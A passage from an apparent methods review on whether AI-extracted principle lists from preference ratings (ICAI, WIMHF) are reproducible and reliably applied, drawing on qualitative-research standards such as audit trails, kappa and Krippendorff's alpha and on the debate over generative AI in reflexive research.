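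| Dependability | The process was consistent, and changes to it are on record | Reliability |
| Confirmability | The findings can be traced to the data | Objectivity |

Researchers often support credibility by member checking, in which they show participants the findings and ask for corrections. For a principle list, they would ask the raters whether they recognise the principles. Researchers using a public dataset usually can't contact the raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues did something similar to member checking when they let participants correct what a program had inferred from their choices. Member checking is also part of this dispute, because Clarke and colleagues count it among the practices that reviewers wrongly demand of everyone.

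Researchers establish dependability and confirmability mainly through an audit trail, a record of the data, notes and decisions that lets an outsider follow how they reached a finding. Audit trails suit language models well because a program can save everything it sends to the model and receives back. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives a model one piece of text at a time and stores each piece with its prompt and output.

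Lu and colleagues tried the tool on 23 interview transcripts about data curation, using three codes from an earlier study. GPT 5.2 coded each transcript twice, and the two runs agreed perfectly on whether each code was present, for a kappa of 1. But the model counted 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures, while the published codebook recorded 28 from a larger set of transcripts. The kappa did not reveal this discrepancy. Lu and colleagues didn't establish whether the model was overcounting or the original researcher had missed some mentions, but the tool had saved the quoted passages, so anyone could check the extra ones.

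A similar record for ICAI would include the pair that prompted each principle, the near-duplicates that clustering removed, and every vote. A reader could then see whether a principle came from a single conversation. The record would be clearer if the coder voted on one principle at a time instead of in batches. Even a complete record would show only the model's inputs and outputs. Lincoln and Guba's auditor would also expect the analyst's notes on why she made each decision, but a model's explanation of its own output may not describe how it arrived at that output.

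An audit trail doesn't replace an agreement test, because an outsider who inspects the record and disagrees with the votes has found a reproducibility problem. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, a practical guide, recommends a procedure for resolving coders' disagreements and an audit trail of changes to the codebook.

### The dispute over generative AI

In late 2025 the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, a statement by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They hold that reflexive thematic analysis and similar approaches are human practices that need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". They consider using a language model inconsistent with the method at every stage, including initial coding, because the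 model has no social position to reflect on. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, mentions in particular the harm to workers who filter toxic content.

The scope of the rejection is disputed. The letter's title and abstract limit it to reflexive research, but De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, points to a line in the letter that says qualitative research in general should remain "a distinctly human practice". A separate position paper by Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, makes the broader claim that generative AI is not methodologically valid in qualitative inquiry.

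De Paoli's reply is partly an experiment. Jowsey and colleagues had earlier asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to do thematic analysis on five public datasets. One contained interviews with 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who worked with such parents. Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents, and fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli objected that the researchers had given the chatbot all the transcripts and all six phases of the analysis in one prompt, and had barely tried to improve on the first result.

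De Paoli repeated the analysis with GPT-4o, one interview and one step at a time. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners, many similar to themes in the original publication. De Paoli then checked a sample of 21 quotations and found all of them in the transcripts, though four had some words left out. The evidence on themes is weaker because De Paoli alone decided which themes matched, mostly from their labels.

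The experiment answers the complaint that language models invent quotations. It doesn't answer the statement's main objection, because De Paoli counts the analysis as a success if it comes close to what human analysts produced. De Paoli takes this approach from Alan Turing, who proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their answers could pass for a person's. Jowsey and colleagues would still object to a similar set of themes, because no researcher had read the interviews from a particular standpoint and could account for that reading. Comparing finished texts can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether a good interpretation can be recognised from the finished text.

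Several other replies appeared in the same journal in 2026. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that generative AI can legitimately support reflexive work under a researcher's close control. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that "generative AI" covers many models, including open ones that researchers can configure themselves. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but thinks they don't justify refusing all use. Greenhalgh would rather ask who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

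ICAI falls on the AI-led side of Greenhalgh's distinction, since it doesn't require a researcher to read any pairs. Friese and colleagues instead defend an approach in which a researcher stays in charge of the reading. So a principle list made with ICAI would have trouble qualifying as reflexive research, even among people who welcome AI in such research.

### Which tradition a principle list belongs to

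Principle lists belong with content analysis because of how researchers validate them. ICAI and WIMHF both test their results by predicting the raters' choices, which a reflexive researcher wouldn't accept as support for a theme. The proposed use, auditing a dataset, also fits content analysis, because people expect an audit to produce much the same result whoever carries it out.

Large datasets also push interpretive work toward codebook analysis, as Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) found with their software, *DeTAILS*. They designed it to support reflexive thematic analysis of Reddit posts. Because there were far too many posts for a person to keep rereading, they had a model draft a codebook from a sample, let the researcher edit it, and then had the model apply it to the rest. They concluded that the result was closer to codebook analysis. The 18 researchers who tested the software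 did reflect on their work, but they often considered whether the model's output was right and thought less about their own assumptions.

Discovering principles is still plausibly interpretive, because the discoverer has to supply reasons that the ratings don't contain. Predictive accuracy doesn't always decide between those reasons. Clifford and colleagues' two selection rules, for example, gave different lists with similar accuracy. A second list that differs from the first may describe something real that the first missed.

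In *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) take this view of inductive coding and reject measures that assume one correct set of codes. Their method merges the codebooks of several coders, human or machine, combining codes that mean nearly the same thing. It then measures how much of the merged codebook each coder found, how much each overlaps with the others, how many codes only that coder found, and how different the coder's overall emphasis was.

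A test of the method used four human coders and four machine coders on 127 messages from an online community of physics teachers and software designers. When one machine coder was secretly given an unrelated conversation, its divergence from the others rose from about 65% to 76%, so the method can detect codes that have nothing to do with the data. But a machine coder told to produce too many codes found a larger share of the merged codebook and scored higher on originality. Anyone using these measures to choose a discoverer would need to limit the number of principles.

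Applying the method to preference data would show which principles several discoverers proposed and which came from only one. Chen and colleagues would regard the unusual ones as possible insights, and a developer could treat them as hypotheses to check. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement between discoverers, and it accommodates the interpretive view while still requiring agreement tests for the votes. Once someone publishes a principle and the percentage of pairs it explains, other coders should be able to get roughly the same percentage.

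Researchers could present a principle list as one interpretation among several, without testing it for agreement. They should then explain, as reflexive researchers do, who chose the dataset, the prompts and the length of the list, and how their own views affected those choices. A developer could still learn from such a list, but could not justify treating it as an audit of the ratings.

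## Whether a second extraction finds the same principles

Anyone who runs ICAI twice on the same ratings should expect two different lists of principles, because the method starts its clustering at random and then picks one principle at random from each cluster. If the lists differ only in wording, a developer can act on either, but if they contain different ideas, the principles the developer acts on depend partly on chance.

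An extraction can be repeated in four ways, and a different list would suggest a different cause in each case:

| What changes | What a different list would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws | The method is unstable |
| The sample of preference pairs | The sample is too small, or raters' reasons vary across the data |
| The model that proposes principles | The list reflects the model as well as the raters |
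| The settings, such as the prompt or the selection rule | The list reflects the researcher's choices |

Repeating the extraction with only the random draws changed tests stability, while repeating it with a different model tests reproducibility. The stability test needs to come first, because if two runs of one model give very different lists of principles, a difference between two models' lists may be due to the random draws alone.

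### Deciding whether two principles match

Comparing two lists of principles is harder than comparing two sets of votes, because someone has to decide which principles count as the same. Findeis and colleagues built synthetic ratings from known rules, one of which was to prefer lemon ice cream over raspberry. In three lists from separate runs, this rule appears as "emphasizes specific flavor (Lemon Ice Cream)", "offers a citrus flavor option" and "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment". A reader who didn't know the rule might not match the first with the third.

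Principles can also differ in how much they cover. One from ICAI+ favours the response that "conveys information accurately and completely" without too many words or too little detail. Another list might split this into separate principles for accuracy, completeness and length. A researcher then has to decide whether to count three matches, one or none.

Comparing principles by their embeddings takes the least work. A program calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of principles, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated, and counts pairs above a cut-off as matches. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Suh and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at 0.70 to compare themes from repeated runs of a language model. A suitable cut-off depends on the embedding model, so researchers can't simply copy one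 from another study. Embeddings also tend to capture a principle's topic better than which response it favours. "Select the more concise response" and "select the longer response" may have similar embeddings because both are about length, although they favour opposite responses in almost every pair.

A language model can judge the matches instead. Movva and colleagues used one to check whether WIMHF's features matched reasons that some raters had written down. They told the model to reject loose matches but ignore direction, so a feature about not discussing AI would match a rater's praise for the discussion of AI. This worked for them because they were asking whether the topic mattered to the rater, but a comparison of principle lists would have to treat those two as opposites.

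Their study also included a control that any comparison of lists needs. They gave the model four features chosen at random from those absent from the pair in question, and it still matched at least one to the rater's reason in a third of cases. Two unrelated lists of principles would probably also have some matches by chance, especially if both contained very general principles.

Chen and colleagues handle differences in wording more carefully when they merge several coders' codebooks. Their program first merges codes with nearly identical labels. A language model then defines each remaining code from its label and the passages the coders applied it to, and the program merges codes whose labels and definitions are both close. A final stage repeats the merging with a looser cut-off. The researchers set each cut-off by reading ten pairs of codes that fell just inside it. Pairs had to mean the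 same thing for the strict cut-off and be at least similar for the looser one.

The eight coders produced 1,509 codes. Merging by label removed 54, merging by label and definition removed about 110, and the loosest merging removed about 650. The coders' average overlap was about eight percentage points higher with the loosest merging than with none, and it also depended on which language model did the merging. The ranking of the coders changed much less. An overlap score is therefore more useful for comparing several lists under the same merging rule than on its own.

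Researchers can also compare principles by the coder's votes. Two principles that receive the same votes on the same pairs are interchangeable for prediction, even if their wording differs. This test would probably treat the citrus principle and the tangy one as the same. It would also treat "more detailed" and "longer" as the same in any dataset where the more detailed responses were always the longer ones, so a researcher would still need to read the principles.

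### Two lists under a strict and a loose rule

For each experiment, Findeis and colleagues printed the lists with the highest, median and lowest accuracy out of six. The table compares the highest-scoring and median lists drawn from 30 pairs in which a group of PRISM raters born in one region preferred the model Mistral 7B to another model. The principles are reordered to line up. Two principles match under a strict rule if their wording is identical, and under a loose rule if they share the same general idea.

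| Highest-scoring list | Median list | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| is concise and to the point | is concise and to the point | Match | Match |
| avoids redundancy and repetition | avoids redundancy and repetition | Match | Match |
| avoids unrelated information | avoids unrelated information | Match | Match |
| is concise and directly addresses the user's concern | is concise and directly addresses the user's statement | No match | Match |
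| provides a direct, concise answer | provides a concise answer without offering additional details | No match | Match |

The lists share three of five principles under the strict rule and all five under the loose one. The perfect score overstates the agreement because each list contains only about two ideas, to be brief and to stay on the subject. Each list repeats these ideas, so a principle has several possible matches in the other list.

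Lists from a second group of raters, based on 80 pairs where they rejected the model Llama 2 7B, have much less in common. The highest-scoring list and the median one share no principle under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, "provides more detailed descriptions" could match "provides more detailed steps", and "offers actionable steps like discussing with employer" could match "emphasizes proactive communication", for two matches out of five. But "detailed steps" fits "actionable steps" at least as well, and pairing those two gives only one match in total.

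The same method and settings therefore gave consistent lists for one group and inconsistent lists for the other. A likely reason is that brevity explained many of the first group's choices, while nothing explained the second group's nearly as well. Accuracy on the pairs used for extraction averaged 77% for the first group and 61% for the second.

### What ICAI's six runs show

Findeis and colleagues ran most of their experiments with six seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random draws. They report the average and spread of reconstruction accuracy across the seeds, but they don't measure how much the lists of principles overlap. Clifford and colleagues and Movva and colleagues don't measure overlap between repeated extractions either.

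The spread of accuracy gives some indirect evidence that the lists differ. With six lists extracted from the reversed AlpacaEval ratings, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%. When GPT-4o used one of the better lists four times, its accuracy stayed between 69% and 71%, so most of the wider range must come from differences between the lists. The highest-scoring list includes a principle favouring "simpler, less engaging language", while the lowest-scoring one favours "more technical language".

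It is less clear whether the repetitions used new data. Findeis and colleagues write that each seed also selected new sets of 65 training pairs and 65 test pairs. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy without any list ranged only from 25% to 29% across the seeds, and six different test sets of that size should have produced more variation. If the pairs stayed the same, random draws alone produced lists that differed by 18 percentage points in accuracy.

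Accuracy seems to vary less with more data. When the researchers used 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs, it stayed between 60% and 63% across six seeds. If the test pairs changed between seeds, the larger test set explains part of the narrower range. The lists of principles may also have become more alike, but accuracy alone can't show this because very different lists can score the same.

Settings can affect stability as well as average accuracy. ICAI's second prompt asks for bad traits. On synthetic ratings that rewarded rude, unhelpful and false answers, dropping this prompt lowered average accuracy from 84% to 63% and raised the standard deviation across seeds from 10 to 31 percentage points. Some runs must have found the rules while others missed them badly.

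With the original AlpacaEval ratings, principles favouring verbose or redundant responses appeared in the lists from three of the six seeds. A developer who ran ICAI once to look for biases would therefore have had roughly an even chance of missing this one. Findeis and colleagues also mention an AlpacaEval list with a principle favouring concise responses, so two runs might have led the developer to opposite corrections.

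### Different models, similar accuracy

In the best-known comparison of discoverers, Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and with GPT-4o-mini. When each model predicted the raters' choices from its own list of principles, DeepSeek was right on 65.7% of the 400 test pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 66.0%, a difference of about one pair.

The lists look quite different. DeepSeek's includes principles about expressing understanding of the user's concern, focusing on relationships and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's has principles favouring responses that invite the user to say more, acknowledge the complexity of celebrity influence or give practical advice on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy doesn't single out one explanation of the ratings.

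They chose this pair of runs because the accuracies were close, so the example shows that similarly accurate lists can differ, but not how often they do. The comparison is by eye and covers only the first ten of each list's 30 principles. A reader who matched principles more loosely might find some overlap, since DeepSeek's "more detailed meal descriptions" and GPT-4o-mini's "more detailed cleaning steps" both favour detail.

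The example also does not show that the choice of model caused the difference. Many of the principles refer to the subject of a single conversation, such as meals, cleaning or a series of books, and which of these end up in the final list depends partly on ICAI's random draw from each group. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to run DeepSeek twice and check whether its two lists resembled each other more than they resembled GPT-4o-mini's.

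The two lists were equally accurate when a language model applied them, but when a majority vote replaced the model, DeepSeek's list reached 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. Chance might account for some of this gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the two lists as equally good explanations.

### The Rashomon effect

Findeis and colleagues had already warned that several lists may explain the same ratings equally well. They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where very different models fit one dataset about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

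Preference ratings are especially likely to fit several different lists of principles equally well, because features of a response tend to occur together. If the more detailed response is also longer and better organised in nine pairs out of ten, only the remaining tenth can help distinguish a list based on detail from one based on length or organisation. A few hundred ratings may include too few of those pairs to tell which list is right.

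Non-uniqueness is less of a problem when a list is used to find harmful principles than when it is used to rule them out. If a harmful principle predicts the ratings well, a developer has reason to worry even if other principles predict them equally well, because a model trained on the ratings might learn the harmful one. But a list without harmful principles is weak evidence that the ratings are free of them. Findeis and colleagues plausibly expect prominent biases to turn up more reliably than minor ones, but the verbosity principles appeared in only half of their AlpacaEval runs.

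The effect also makes it easy to choose a convenient explanation. Findeis and colleagues worry that someone could pick whichever of several equally accurate accounts of a demographic group's preferences supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning with every list it generates. Researchers could reduce the risk by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing all the lists.

### The effect of the selection rule

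Two lists can differ even when they come from the same candidates. With a language model as executor, ICAI's original ranking rule gave an average test accuracy of 64.1%, and the majority-vote rule that Clifford and colleagues substituted for it gave 64.5%. With ICAI+ candidates, the two rules gave 66.4% and 66.0%.

The published lists show the first ten principles that each rule selected from one set of AlpacaEval candidates. For ordinary ICAI, three of the ten were identical under both rules, or four if "uses bullet points" is loosely matched with "uses a list format". For ICAI+, only one was identical. Two random selections of ten from ICAI+'s 50 candidates would share two on average, so the top ten depended almost entirely on the rule.

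The complete lists must overlap more, since each rule chose 30 of the same 50 ICAI+ candidates and at least ten therefore appear in both. But readers will probably pay most attention to the first few principles, and those gave different impressions. Five of the original rule's first ten ICAI+ principles were variations on giving specific examples or details. The new rule's first ten also covered numerical constraints, formatting and the use of metaphors. A developer who saw only the first version might conclude that the raters cared about little besides detail.

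### Retraining WIMHF

WIMHF also has random steps. Training a sparse autoencoder usually starts from random values, and the language model describes each feature from a random sample of pairs. Movva and colleagues don't report retraining the autoencoder with new seeds to check whether it finds the same features.

They did repeat one later step. Using a dataset that identifies its raters, they estimated how much people disagreed about each of 31 features, then made the same estimates from two separate halves of the raters. The two halves' rankings of the features correlated at 0.77. This suggests the estimates of disagreement are fairly stable, but both sets of estimates used the same features, so the comparison doesn't test whether a new autoencoder would find them again.

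Research on much larger autoencoders gives some reason for doubt. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the internal activity of language models with only the seed changed. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that keep only the largest feature values for each input were more sensitive to the seed than an older design. WIMHF uses a version of the more sensitive design.

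However, WIMHF has only 32 features, so there are far fewer ways to divide an idea among them. It also trains the first eight to reconstruct the input without the others, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features. Movva and colleagues say this makes the results less dependent on the number of features chosen. WIMHF may well be more stable than the large autoencoders, but testing this would require retraining it.

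The WIMHF paper's comparison with ICAI shows how much a list can depend on the method. It used the top ten items from both methods together to predict choices in each of five datasets, and 34 of WIMHF's 50 features and 21 of ICAI's 50 principles remained statistically significant. Each method therefore found predictors that the other missed. ICAI's top ten for Chatbot Arena didn't include users' preference for headings and lists, or their tendency to choose unsafe responses over refusals. ICAI's significant principles were usually more general, such as one favouring "creativity and clarity".

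### Themes from repeated runs

Qualitative research provides a more direct test of whether repeated analysis finds the same themes. Jain and colleagues gave three language models the transcript of an interview with a therapist who combined art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each model analysed it six times with different seeds and a temperature of 0.7, which allows some variation in wording. A program then grouped similar themes and kept those that appeared in at least three of a model's six runs.

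Gemini 2.5 Pro produced six such themes, GPT-4o five and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four. Only one of these 15, Claude's theme about integrating art with psychedelics, appeared in all six runs of its model. Five appeared in only three runs, including Gemini's themes about group work and Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy.

The counts of recurring themes are safer evidence than the reported kappas, which suggest far more consistency (0.91 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude). Jain and colleagues say they calculated kappa from the presence or absence of themes in each pair of runs, but the values are hard to reconcile with the counts. Six runs make 15 pairs. A theme found in five runs gives agreement in ten of those pairs, and a theme found in three runs gives agreement in six. Since none of Gemini's themes appeared in every run, its runs can have agreed on at most two-thirds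 of the judgments on average, and kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement.

The comparison between models again depends heavily on how themes are matched. Jain and colleagues report that "Creative Liberation" was a recurring theme for GPT-4o and Claude but not for Gemini, and they suggest that the models interpreted the interview differently. Yet Gemini had nearly the same theme under a different label, "Overcoming Creative Blocks", about a client who got past perfectionism and began to paint. Claude's description of "Creative Liberation" also mentions overcoming perfectionism, through ketamine and art therapy.

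One interview can't show how stable such analyses usually are. The interview is probably an easier case than preference data, because the therapist explained her methods and described her clients, while a discoverer reading preference pairs has to guess the raters' reasons.

Counting how often a theme recurs would transfer easily to principle lists. A researcher could run ICAI ten times, group the matching principles under a stated rule, and report how many runs produced each one. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Findeis and colleagues estimated about $2.20 per seed for their main AlpacaEval experiments. Discarding every principle that doesn't recur would be a mistake, because a rare one may describe a real preference that is absent from most runs' lists. The researcher could first test it on new pairs.

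## Whether different coders apply a principle in the same way

A list of principles is of little use if each reader interprets them differently, even if every extraction produces the same list. Researchers test for this by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the coder. Clifford and colleagues used six language models as coders. They sampled ten of the ICAI principles that each model had discovered, 60 in total, and had all six models vote on them for the test pairs. They then did the same with ICAI+ principles.

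Different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair of responses. When both marked it as applicable, they chose the same response 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, which is the ICAI+ figure.) When one model voted twice on the same principles, it agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on whether they applied and 80.5% of the time on which response the principles favoured.

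The average agreement rates hide large differences between pairs of models. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o chose the same response 79.9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did so only 65.4% of the time. All five pairings with GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, fell between 65% and 68%, and without them the average rises to about 75%. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another about 79% of the time, nearly as often as the average model agreed with itself. These figures are rough because each is an average over only three datasets, and agreement varied widely between datasets.

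### Converting the percentages to kappa

Clifford and colleagues don't report kappa. The values below are new calculations from their percentages and depend on assumptions about how often coders use each label.

For the choice between responses, the researchers included every pair in both orders, so it is reasonable to assume that each response gets half the votes. Two coders voting at random would then agree half the time, so kappa is (0.722 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44. The same formula gives 0.61 for one model voting twice.

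Chance agreement on whether a principle applies depends on how often the coders apply it. If both coders apply a principle to 10% of pairs, they will agree by chance on 0.10² + 0.90² = 82% of them. With observed agreement of 82.8%, kappa is then (0.828 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.04. If they apply it to 25% of pairs, chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.828 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.54.

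| Judgment | Assumption | Kappa, different models | Kappa, same model twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response the principle favours | Votes split evenly | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Whether the principle applies | 10% coverage | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Whether the principle applies | 25% coverage | 0.54 | 0.65 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, these values range from "slight" to just inside "substantial". None reaches 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, even when the two coders are the same model. Krippendorff set that minimum for alpha, but alpha and kappa are almost equal when both coders use the labels at the same rates.

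Suppose two models each apply a principle to 250 of 1,000 pairs of responses, and agree on whether it applies in 828 of the 1,000. Both apply it to 164 pairs, and only one applies it to another 172. They favour the same response in about 118 of the 164 pairs, which is only about 35% of the 336 pairs where at least one model applied the principle.

ICAI+ raised agreement on the favoured response only slightly, to 73.0%, for a kappa of 0.46. Agreement on applicability fell to 80.9%, and Clifford and colleagues attribute most of the drop to GPT-5.4-nano. The applicability percentages are misleading, though, because ICAI+ principles apply much more often. The principles selected for the final lists covered about 17% of test pairs on average with ICAI and about 50% with ICAI+. At those rates, kappa for applicability is about 0.38 with ICAI and 0.62 with ICAI+. Both values are probably too high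 for a typical principle, since coverage varied widely within each list and chance agreement is higher for principles that apply to very few or nearly all pairs. The sampled principles may also have had different coverage from the selected ones. Even so, ICAI+ may have made applicability clearer than it appears from the raw percentages.

No agreement figure is very informative for very rare principles. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), in which three models coded students' written answers, reports a separate kappa only for codes that appear in at least 5% of answers. Many ICAI principles would fall below that threshold. In six of Clifford and colleagues' 18 configurations, at least half of the selected principles applied to fewer than 5% of test pairs.

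### How much a single model varies

Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models reflects different interpretations of the principles. Judging by their figures, however, more of it comes from instability within each model. Different models disagreed about the favoured response 27.8% of the time, while a single model contradicted its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time. Two models with that level of instability would still disagree 19.5% of the time even if they interpreted every principle identically. Differences in interpretation would then account for only the remaining 8 percentage points or so, about 30% of the disagreement.

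Vague wording may still cause much of the instability, because a model is more likely to change its answer when a principle doesn't settle the case. But a developer can't solve the problem just by always using the same coder.

The instability is surprising because every model ran at temperature 0. Clifford and colleagues don't explain it, but one possible cause is that the coder votes on several principles in one prompt, so a principle may have appeared alongside different principles in each run.

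Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) also found variation at temperature 0. They used 116 quotations from online discussions among software engineers. Researchers had sorted these into seven codes related to psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash each coded the quotations ten times with each of two prompts. One prompt gave only the names of the codes and some rules for choosing between them, while the other included coded examples.

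The researchers compared each run with the human codes. With the first prompt, Gemini's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, so agreement in a single run could have been either "fair" or "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. DeepSeek's ranged from 0.294 to 0.354 and Haiku's from 0.363 to 0.427. Adding examples reduced the standard deviation of Haiku's kappas from 0.018 to 0.011 but made little difference to the other two models.

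These ranges understate the instability, because two runs with the same kappa could have made their mistakes on different quotations. Gemini's best and worst runs must have differed on at least nine or so quotations to produce such different kappas. Alshaikh and colleagues don't report how often two runs gave a quotation the same code, which would measure stability directly.

### Eight models and a shared codebook

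The most thorough comparison of models as coders comes from qualitative research. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, wanted to know how far the results of a qualitative study depend on the language model that writes and applies its codebook. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the interviews and divide them into units once, so that every model codes the same pieces of text.
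2. Give every model the same sample of interviews and the same instructions for writing a codebook.
3. Have each model write a codebook, and check that it has all the required parts.
4. Choose one of these codebooks as a shared reference.
5. Have each model code all the units several times with its own codebook and several times with the shared one.
6. Compare the codebooks' size and coverage, and measure agreement within and between models.
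7. Measure how evenly the coders used the codes in the shared codebook.
8. Relate the differences to the study's conclusions, and list what a person still needs to check.

Tamme and colleagues applied this to 668 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted in one organisation on six themes, such as AI training and employee engagement. The interviews yielded 13,166 units, most of them no longer than 80 words. Eight models from five companies each wrote one codebook per theme after reading 15 interviews. Every code needed a definition, an example, and rules for what to include and exclude. Each model then coded everything three times with its own codebooks and three times with those written by Claude Opus 4.8.

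A unit could receive several codes, so the researchers used a version of alpha that counts overlapping codes as partial agreement. If one run assigns "stress" and "working hours" to a remark and another assigns only "stress", the difference counts as two-thirds of a full disagreement.

| Model | Codes per codebook (average) | Alpha within model, own codebook | Alpha within model, shared codebook |
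|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 0.831 | 0.856 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Six of the eight models agreed with themselves above Krippendorff's stricter threshold of 0.800 when they used their own codebooks. Alpha between models on the shared codebook was only 0.661 to 0.724, depending on the theme. Four themes passed the 0.667 minimum and two narrowly missed it. A researcher who tested only whether a model agreed with itself would have judged the coding reliable, although another model with the same codebook would have coded many units differently.

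Models were no more consistent when applying their own codebooks, and five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent when applying Opus's. Writing a codebook therefore doesn't seem to give a model a private understanding of the codes that helps it apply them consistently, though the models could see who had written each codebook. The four Anthropic models agreed with one another slightly more than the other four did, with an average alpha of about 0.71 against 0.68. But an Anthropic model had written the shared codebook, so this is weak evidence about whether models from the same company tend to code alike.

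The codebooks also differed. For remarks about workload, Opus used separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, protected time, and stress, while GPT-4.1 used three broader codes. Having more codes didn't reliably improve coverage. DeepSeek had the most codes but assigned at least one to only 66% of units, compared with 74% for Opus. The models also differed in which codes they treated as matters of degree. On employee engagement, Haiku treated 15 of its 16 codes as ordered scales, while DeepSeek treated none of its 27 as such.

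Agreement was higher in Tamme and colleagues' study than in Clifford and colleagues' experiment, where the estimated kappas for the favoured response were 0.61 within models and 0.44 between them. Definitions and exclusion rules probably helped, since an ICAI principle has neither. But coding a short remark is also easier than comparing two long responses, and the models in Tamme and colleagues' study were mostly newer.

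Some features of the study also make its figures less certain. Two runs that assigned no code to a unit counted as agreeing, and when the models used their own codebooks, they left between a quarter and two-fifths of units uncoded, sometimes because the output failed. Settings differed between models, and when the researchers reduced Gemini's reasoning budget in a small side test, its agreement with itself rose from 0.760 to 0.815. No person checked the codes, so the study can't show which model was right.

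### Vague and compound principles

Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which is visible on the surface of a text, from latent content, which a coder has to infer. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, note that human coders apply manifest codes more reliably and that other researchers have seen similar differences with language models.

In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 1,881 remarks by online mathematics tutors into 11 types. Agreement with a reference set of labels was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support, which tutors express in familiar phrases such as "Great job!" It was often below 0.20 for types that depend on the tutor's intention. For example, "What next?" might be a prompt to continue, part of a planned sequence of steps, or an attempt to find out how the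 student is thinking.

Many principles require the coder to make inferences. "Select the response that emphasizes mood-setting elements" doesn't specify what sets a mood or how much of it counts as emphasis. Models may differ in how broadly they interpret such a principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested this with rules from an AI constitution. Five models judged whether responses complied with each rule, and for many rules at least one model dissented in some cases. Telling a model to interpret a rule broadly or narrowly could reverse its judgment. Without such an instruction, how broadly a model tended to interpret a rule varied by model and by rule.

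Coders can still disagree about reasons that people state in words. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used five models to code the reasons people gave in 200 posts about the Keep4o movement, a campaign by users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alpha among the models was about 0.60 on the same partial-credit measure that Tamme and colleagues used.

Compound principles create a different problem, because the coder has to make several judgments to reach one vote. A coder applying "Select the response that uses more specific and professional language" has no rule for choosing when one response is more specific and the other more professional. If two coders agree on each part of a four-part principle 90% of the time, independently of the other parts, they will agree on all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Many, though not all, of those disagreements will affect the vote.

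In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), two models applied the same codebook to 97 records from Moltbook, an online community of AI agents. Their kappa was only 0.37 on whether a record contained a "strong claim", which required a combination of four criteria. The researchers had chosen the sample so that the first model had found a strong claim in about half the records, so the low kappa isn't explained by strong claims being rare.

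The conditions and exceptions in ICAI+ principles also give coders more to disagree about, which may be why agreement on the favoured response barely changed. Some are hard to follow. For example, one principle favours accurate, actionable instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus", in which case the coder should prioritise accuracy. It is unclear when this exception would change a vote.

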